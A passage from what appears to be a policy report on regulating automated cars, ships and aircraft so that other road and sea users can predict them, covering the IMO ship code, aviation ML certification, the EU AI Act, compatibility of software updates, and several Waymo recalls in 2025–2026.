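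Predictability comes mainly through the COLREGs, which require manoeuvres that other ships can readily notice. The Code's provision on human-centred design covers the system's "expected users" and their working environment, which fits a remote operator better than an officer on a passing tanker. Under its validation provision, remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios, but officers on other ships are not mentioned. Another aim of the Code is for ships to coexist without "negatively impacting each other", which an owner could reasonably cite when proposing a test with outside officers. The owner and the flag state already have to agree on the evaluation criteria, so they can include such a test without a change to the Code.

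IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) presents the Code as a way to bring "AI-enabled" ships into global shipping, but the Code's chapter on software has no separate requirements for learned functions. All software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes", to the extent that relevant personnel understand it appropriately, which may be difficult for a neural network. Systems should also be able to adapt to changing environments, while their software should perform consistently and stably. A ship can meet both aims if it always gives way at a safe range and adjusts that range to visibility in a known way, but the aims are harder to reconcile if retraining changes the range for reasons nobody can explain.

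The IMO plans to use experience with the voluntary Code to write a mandatory one, which it would adopt in 2030 and bring into force in 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The framework for collecting experience is due for discussion in December 2026. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, which could include reports from ships that met an autonomous vessel as well as from the vessel's owner. Without reports from other ships, the IMO might learn that an autonomous vessel completed a hundred voyages but not that ferries repeatedly had to move out of its way.

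Flag-state approval creates another problem, because a ship may be certified by a distant country and then sail among fishing boats whose skippers have never dealt with that country's authorities. At the IMO, one coastal state insisted on its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. A coastal state could use such a right to ask for evidence from local seafarers, but if every port required the ship to behave differently, foreign officers would find it harder to predict.

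### Classification societies and inland waters

Classification societies set technical rules for ships and inspect the ships, often on behalf of flag states. Under the Code, an authorised society can issue an autonomous ship's certificate. The societies' international association, IACS, contributed definitions and technical advice during the drafting (IACS, 2026). DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that the Code applies to each automated function separately, even when a crew handles the rest of the ship.

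DNV also has class rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships, and in 2023 it published a recommended practice for assuring systems that use AI. These give an owner much more detail than the Code about what evidence to prepare. A class notation can show an insurer which functions a ship automates, but an officer on another vessel who meets the ship at night can't see the notation. But if the notation required a particular passing distance, officers could learn to expect that distance from every ship with the notation.

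An expert group set up by the European Commission developed separate operational guidelines for European trials. Inland waterways add local rules that a policy trained at sea may not account for. When two vessels meet on the Rhine, the one going upstream chooses the passing side. To pass starboard to starboard, it shows a light-blue board with a flashing white light, and the vessel coming downstream must pass on that side. An autonomous barge that turned to starboard, as it would at sea, would steer into the path of a skipper who had signalled correctly. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine defines levels of automation from 0 to 5, but the skipper could not tell from a barge's level whether it recognises the blue board.

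### Approval in the air

Aviation authorities usually examine software much more closely than road regulators do. Under DO-178C, the main standard for conventional airborne software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can't trace requirements through a neural network in the same way, because no identifiable group of parameters corresponds to a requirement such as "climb if the other aircraft is below".

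The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have spent several years on a joint document to fill this gap, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It concentrates on the data, training and testing behind models that developers freeze before use. An applicant can rely fully on such a standard only once an authority accepts it as a means of showing compliance. EASA and the FAA are still developing their approach to machine learning through the guidance, proposals and roadmap described earlier. Meanwhile, a manufacturer with an unusual learned function has to agree with the authority on how to assess it, and the FAA can write special conditions for a design that existing rules do not cover.

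This work is mainly about whether an aircraft is safe and whether its crew and operator can supervise it. Other pilots can predict what an aircraft will do mostly because of air traffic control, right-of-way rules and coordinated collision avoidance. A learned function that only recognises runways may therefore need little evidence that other pilots can predict the aircraft. A function that chooses an avoiding turn needs much more, even if its developer has already proved that the turn keeps the aircraft apart.

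Approval rules can change what people have to expect, as with drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for these drones, Part 108, under which manufacturers would declare that a drone meets accepted industry standards. Without such rules, operators need individual waivers or exemptions. The proposal would also change right of way. Drones would still have to yield to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically and, in some places, such as near airports, to those that don't. Elsewhere, aircraft that don't broadcast their position would generally have to keep clear of drones.

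The FAA argues that a drone can easily detect a broadcast, whereas equipment that detects every silent aircraft is heavier and more expensive. A pilot without a transmitter may find it very hard to carry out the duty in return. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and move away. At 100 knots, the pilot covers about 640 metres in that time. A drone one metre across is very hard to see from that distance, so the pilot might never know that the duty applied.

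### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to automated cars, marine equipment or drones, which Article 2 leaves largely to the existing EU sector laws listed in Section B of Annex I. When the European Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA's proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness are an early example.

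The Act as passed treats some products differently, including recreational craft, because the law covering them is listed in Section A of the same annex. The high-risk requirements would apply directly to a leisure boat if its steering used AI as a safety component and the boat needed an independent conformity assessment. A self-steering yacht and a self-steering cargo ship could then use the same channel under different rules about their AI.

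Applying the EU AI Act directly would not do much for predictability anyway. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation or person using it, to interpret the output. That requirement does not cover other people nearby, such as a cyclist beside an automated bus.

### Who asks for predictability, and who decides what proves it

| Regime | Status | What it asks for on behalf of other users | Who decides what counts as proof |
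|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | Expected to take effect around 30 January 2027 | Driving at least as safe as a competent and careful human's | The manufacturer argues its case to an approval authority |
| British safety principles | Consultation draft, June 2026 | Predictable behaviour and clear signals | The Secretary of State, at authorisation |
| Autonomous ship code | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | Compliance with the COLREGs, including noticeable manoeuvres | The owner and flag state agree on criteria |
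| EASA and FAA approval of machine learning | Guidance and proposals | Mainly compliance with right-of-way and traffic control rules | The authority, often using detailed industry standards |
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024, mostly indirect for these products | No separate duty of predictability | Mainly the authorities under each sector's own laws |

Britain's rules are the most explicit about predictability, while aviation regulators usually give developers the most detailed instructions on how to prove safety. None of these regimes specifies how an applicant should show that other people can predict what its system will do.

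Regulators could set a fixed pass mark, such as 95% of pedestrians correctly predicting whether a car will stop. Manufacturers would know what to aim for, and the public could compare different makers' cars. But a fixed mark would be too easy to meet at a quiet crossing and perhaps impossible at a busy junction, where even human drivers are hard to predict.

Requiring a common method and a comparison with careful human drivers in the same scenes seems better. Suppose people misread careful drivers 5% of the time, and a regulator wants evidence that they misread an automated car at most two percentage points more often. If people in fact misread both equally often, a study would need about 1,500 people watching each kind of driver to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the car is within that margin. A robotaxi company could afford such a study. For an autonomous ship,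 there may not be 1,500 officers who know the strait, so a flag state would have to accept a wider margin, or ask fewer officers to judge more encounters each and account for the fact that one officer's answers tend to be alike.

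## Updating the system and monitoring it in service

An authority approves a system based on tests, and people then become familiar with its behaviour by encountering it. A fleet update can undermine both the test evidence and that familiarity. The developer can repeat the tests before releasing the new version, but people who share the road or the water with it can learn its new behaviour only after the release.

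### When a better model is worse for the people around it

Suppose a company's robotaxis pass two zebra crossings equally often. The old software always stops at the first crossing but fails to stop in 3% of approaches to the second. People who cross there every day know this, so they step straight out at the first crossing but check at the second, where they avoid 95% of the cars that don't stop. An update then reduces the failure rate at the second crossing from 3% to 1% but raises it at the first from zero to 1%.

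| | Car fails to stop | Car fails to stop and the pedestrian steps out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.5% | 0.075% |
| New version, first weeks | 1.0% | 0.525% |
| New version, once people check at both crossings | 1.0% | 0.05% |

The update removes a third of the failures but at first makes dangerous encounters seven times as common. The new version is safer than the old one once everyone has learned to check at both crossings, although some people will learn this from a near miss with a car.

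Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this effect with people in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Participants in an online game judged whether products on an assembly line were faulty. They could accept a computer's recommendation or work out the answer themselves, at some cost. Accepting a wrong recommendation lost them more than accepting a right one earned, so they benefited from learning where the computer tended to go wrong. Partway through, the researchers replaced the computer's model with a more accurate one. People's results improved if the new model made its mistakes where the old one had, but got worse if it made them in cases where people had learned to trust the computer, even though the new model was more accurate overall.

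The researchers measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They then retrained models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy is an extra penalty during training:

total loss = *L*(all cases) + λ*L*(cases the old model got right)

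Here *L* is the usual penalty for errors. Raising λ penalizes new errors more heavily, so the new model stays correct on more of the cases the old one got right, but it may be less accurate on others.

Engineers had already studied changes between versions, which they called "churn", but mainly as a nuisance for whoever maintains the software. Bansal and colleagues considered how such changes affect people who have learned to work with it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) found that new errors can appear even when the training data stay the same, because training involves chance. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) measured such errors in image classifiers, calling them negative flips, and reduced them by keeping the new model close to the old one on the examples the old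 one had got right.

Players in the assembly-line game found out after each decision whether they had been right. A pedestrian who meets a robotaxi twice a week gets much less feedback. She may rely on the car less than the players relied on the computer, but she will also take longer to notice that it has changed.

### Counting negative flips

Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of a driving system through the same 10,000 scenarios, and the number of failures falls from 300 to 200.

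| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,580 | 120 | 9,700 |
| Old version fails | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

Of the 200 failures, 120 are new, so the system has become worse on 1.2% of the scenarios. The compatibility score is 9,580 out of 9,700, or 98.8%. That isn't unusually bad, since about 194 failures would be new if the two versions failed independently. But if a developer reports only that failures fell by a third, the number of negative flips could be anywhere from 0 to 200.

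The count needs checking before anyone acts on it. If the simulator or the model involves randomness, two runs of the old version will also give different results on some scenarios. If the results differ on 80, with about 40 going from pass to fail, perhaps 40 of the 120 flips are noise. The rest may differ greatly in importance, since stopping half a metre too far forward and driving past a child each count as one flip. They may also be concentrated in one kind of place. If 60 of them involve the same kind of junction, the people who live near such junctions get most of the harm from an update that helps the city as a whole.

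Pass marks also don't reveal some changes that other users would notice. The autonomous ship that gives way at four miles instead of six passes the test in both versions, so it produces no negative flip, but such a change can mislead an officer. Even repairing a fault can surprise people, because local drivers may be used to going first at a turn where robotaxis have always hesitated. A developer should therefore separately count the scenarios in which both versions pass but a person nearby could tell them apart.

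### Going through a release

If a company wants its robotaxis to stop braking for plastic bags, its engineers should write down the intended change as a driver behind would see it before they train the new model: hard stops for light debris should fall by half, cars should still stop for solid objects, and nothing should change at crossings. Without that record, if the cars are found six weeks later to be approaching crossings faster, the engineers can't tell whether the change was intended.

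Regression tests check that the new version can still do what the old version could. The engineers should decide in advance which negative flips (cases the old version handled correctly and the new one does not) will block the release regardless of the average result, such as any failure to stop for a person. The test set should include a scenario for each fault the company has repaired, so that a later update cannot reintroduce it unnoticed.

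The company also has to compare the two versions in situations where neither fails. It can run both on the same recorded journeys and list the moments when they differ by more than a set amount, for example when one starts braking more than half a second before the other. Engineers then separate the intended differences from the unintended ones. They have to explain every unintended difference, even if it looks harmless, because the same cause may have worse effects in a scene that nobody recorded.

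If the new version passes, a few cars should get it first. The fairest comparison is with cars still running the old version on the same streets in the same week, because weather and school holidays also change how people drive. However, this mixes cars that look identical but behave differently, which temporarily makes both versions harder to predict. Updating one district at a time lets residents get used to one version, but makes the comparison less reliable. A company could run the mixed trial briefly, with few cars, and then update district by district.

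When an update changes how a vehicle, ship or aircraft behaves, the people who will encounter it should be told what they will see. When Waymo opened its freeway service in stages in November 2025, riders who had signed up for new features got it first, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports that the company coordinated closely with the California Highway Patrol. Seafarers and pilots already have official notices that could include information about new behaviour. Road users have no equivalent, so a company has to directly contact the schools, bus operators, emergency services and disability groups most affected. Most pedestrians will never read a notice, which is a reason to keep noticeable changes small and infrequent.

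Finally, the company should keep the old version ready to reinstall, decide beforehand what would trigger its return, and name someone with the authority to order it. Reinstalling it is another change for other road users and brings back its faults. If the new version fixed something dangerous, it may be better to keep it and limit where the cars drive while engineers prepare a correction.

### The release that drove past school buses

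Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 shows how a change in one part of the software can cause trouble in another. Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

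According to Waymo, the features for making way had been harmless until then. A regression test with a school bus might have missed the problem too, because the cars did slow or stop at first. To catch it, the test would have had to run until the car started moving again.

Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and in October engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send a correction outside the normal release schedule. The 3,067 affected vehicles received it in stages from 5 November, and the last were corrected on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

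A more cautious rollout might not have caught this. NHTSA said the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Twelve citations in about seven weeks is a little under one per million miles. If only 5% of the cars had carried the new release, Waymo could have expected one citation about every twelve weeks. Cases without a citation were probably more common, and monitoring could have found those. Deliberately testing a rare and dangerous scene is much quicker than waiting for a small group of cars to encounter it.

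The original fault was a misplaced adaptation in which the car behaved unexpectedly by making way for the school bus. Waymo's correction ranks staying stopped for a flashing school bus above getting out of another vehicle's way. This should restore the behaviour that parents and children expect, but whether it has is in dispute. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo had reported the repair complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

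### Rules for changing approved software

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates for road vehicles in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs an audited system for managing updates, and the system's certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If so, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before release; otherwise, it can send the update out and keep records. If an update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

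The regulation also requires the manufacturer to tell the vehicle's user what an update is for and what it changes, but this does little for a cyclist in the next lane. Whether the manufacturer must go back to the authority does not depend on what other people notice. An update that made a car pull away from junctions half a second sooner might stay within everything the authority had approved, although pedestrians there would see the difference.

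Medical regulators can approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a device that uses machine learning submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale, although, as explained earlier, most of the Act's requirements apply to vehicles, ships and aircraft only indirectly.

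Such a plan could suit an autonomous ship. The flag state might allow each release to change the distance at which the ship gives way by up to 10%, if the release passes agreed tests. But permitted changes add up. If five releases in a row each shorten the distance by 10%, a ship that gave way at 6 miles will end up giving way at about 3.5. The plan should therefore apply the 10% limit to the total change since local officers last learned the distance, rather than to the change since the previous release.

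The United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, relies more on correcting problems afterwards. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it investigates incidents that may involve safety defects. California requires permits, and its 2024 rules (California Code of Regulations, *Amendment of Application*) required an amended application before certain changes, such as a move to a different level of automation. In August 2026, the state's public utilities commission ruled on Waymo's request for approval of a new vehicle platform and of a passenger safety plan for new service areas (CPUC, 2026). A regulator can readily identify changes like these. A new method for predicting other road users' intentions had a greater effect on children getting off a school bus, but it is much harder to recognise from outside as a change that needs approval.

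Recall notices are a poor way for other users to learn of a change, because they often come after it. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because cars running it had sometimes hit chains and gates. It had finished updating the cars months earlier. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that federal law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even if it has already repaired it. In the school bus case, Waymo completed the update on 17 November and decided on a recall on 2 December. The notices are useful to investigators because they give a dated account of what went wrong.

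### What to watch once the system is in service

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether an update has made a car more surprising. If a new release ran on 5% of a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, another vehicle would rear-end one of the updated cars about once in 38 weeks, at the rate that Teoh and colleagues found. Hard braking by the vehicle behind is far more frequent. If it happened 50 times a week with the old version, the weekly count would vary by about seven by chance, so a rise to 75 would stand out in the first week. Safety engineers call such a measure a leading indicator because it changes before the crash rate does.

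A company can record several such signs with the sensors its cars already carry, though each also has innocent explanations.

| What the sensors record | What a rise may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking by the vehicle behind | The car's stops surprise following drivers | Heavier traffic |
| The gap that following drivers leave | They have learned to distrust its braking | Rain, or faster roads |
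| Pedestrians stepping out before the car slows | They rely on it to give way | A new school or bus stop |
| Drivers cutting in front | They expect it to leave room | Roadworks that close a lane |
| Horns near the car | It is delaying or puzzling people | A football match |

The company should read these signs together, because other users can hide a problem by adapting to it. In the earlier example of hard braking, a driver who learns to stay 2 seconds behind robotaxis instead of 1.5 has 1.7 seconds to react instead of 1.2. Hard braking and crashes both become rarer, and the company may credit its software. But the improvement depends on the larger gap, and visitors to the city won't leave one that large.

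The benefit of a safety feature can also shrink as people adapt to it. The United States has required a third, high-mounted brake light on new cars since the 1986 model year. In *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars and Light Trucks*, Kahane and Hertz (1998) found that the lamp reduced the number of cars hit from behind by 8.5% in 1987, but by about 4.3% in the long run. Drivers presumably reacted more strongly while the light was still unusual. A trial of a new display on a few robotaxis may overstate its long-term value for the same reason, so a developer should measure its effect again after a year or two, once people are used to it.

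When people come to depend on a behaviour, the next release has to take that into account. If pedestrians now step out while the car is still 30 metres away, an update that makes it brake later is more dangerous than it would have been when the service opened. The developer should give the simulated pedestrians in the regression tests the habits now observed in real ones.

Sensors don't record what people thought, so companies also need reports from people outside the company. Aviation and shipping have confidential schemes, such as Britain's CHIRP, through which pilots and seafarers can describe events that alarmed them. Street users mostly have only a complaints line, and the car may be gone before anyone can read its number. Some of the best evidence about school buses came from the schools' video. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and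 Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The regulations also require companies to report system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles driven.

### More assertive driving

In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more like taxi drivers, and a Waymo manager told the paper that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* also mentions reports that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive. The evidence is mostly press interviews and people's impressions. Recall filings describe safety defects, so they don't record an intended change in driving style.

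If the reports are right, the old driving style was poorly adapted to busy streets, where a car that holds out for a perfect gap may wait a long time and annoy everyone behind it. The new, more assertive style surprised people who had learned that these cars always hold back. Nobody ordered a remedy, and other road users had to adjust. Drivers new to the city may have found the assertive cars easier to predict than the timid ones, because the assertive cars drove more like everyone else. A company could settle such questions by publishing, for each software release, how long its cars wait at junctions and how small a gap they accept.

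### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. The car adapted too little to a hazard it had detected. Surprise was a smaller part of the problem, because human drivers also misjudge floods, though a car that loses control in the water endangers anyone nearby.

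The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at risk of flooding. It called this an interim measure while it developed a final remedy, and NHTSA replied that Waymo must describe that remedy in an amended report. The measure narrowed the operational design domain without changing how the cars drive, so other road users had nothing new to learn. It apparently did not keep the cars out of all floodwater. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

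### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Automated vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, the term ISO 21448 also uses for such limits, and said emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. The letter names no company and gives no counts, so it does not show how often any one fleet did this.

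In these failures, the vehicle adapts too little and behaves unexpectedly. A firefighter who lays a hose across a street assumes that drivers will see the fire engine, the lights and the smoke and stay back, and she has no attention to spare for a car that doesn't. The letter announced meetings by the end of July at which developers would present their solutions, but it did not itself change anything on the street. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* adds that the agency has begun drafting safety guidance and performance standards.

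California had already adopted a more direct measure in April. Local emergency officials can send companies an electronic order to keep out of an area, and the companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Firefighters can then expect the street to stay clear without relying on each car to recognise a fire. Cars still need to recognise fire engines themselves, because the order can't help in the first few minutes of an emergency, before anyone has had time to send it. Even after it is sent, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour can cover a mile in two minutes.

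### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks lasted through most of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which gives Waymo's account of the first part, lists 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

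In some cases the software had not recognised the construction zone, and in others it had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The new software recognised the zones better, ranked them above those other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that a spokesman called them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless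 freeway rides everywhere, though it kept testing with people behind the wheel. According to CBS News, the department said the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The one for closed lanes had no final remedy yet. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news site's summary of the filings, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 after the June repair, compared with 13 before it. The repair clearly did not end the problem, but it isn't possible to say whether it reduced the rate of incidents without knowing the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

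Road crews work a few feet from traffic because they expect drivers to stay on the other side of the cones. A car that enters the closed lane has adapted too little to a temporary change in the road and broken the expectation that the crew's safety depends on. The same was true of the traffic break on Interstate 280, a manoeuvre in which police cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car, as he thinks any other driver would. Software that can't classify a scene could similarly copy the drivers around it, which would at least be what the police expect.

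The ban took driverless Waymos off freeways, so crews and police there no longer had to predict what the cars would do. Some of the trips presumably moved to city streets, where other road users met more of the cars. The state will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work. Those corrections will change the cars' behaviour again, and road crews will still be unable to tell a corrected car from an uncorrected one.

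The other recall concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo stopped on 8 May when an officer signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The software had apparently stopped applying the officer's instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. The ship software AIM has a similar lack of memory. Drivers waved through by an officer rely on the stopped traffic to stay stopped, so the car's movement was unexpected as well as poorly adapted. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. The public notice followed two weeks later, so for most of that time drivers at such junctions had no official warning that a Waymo might start moving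 before the officer told it to.
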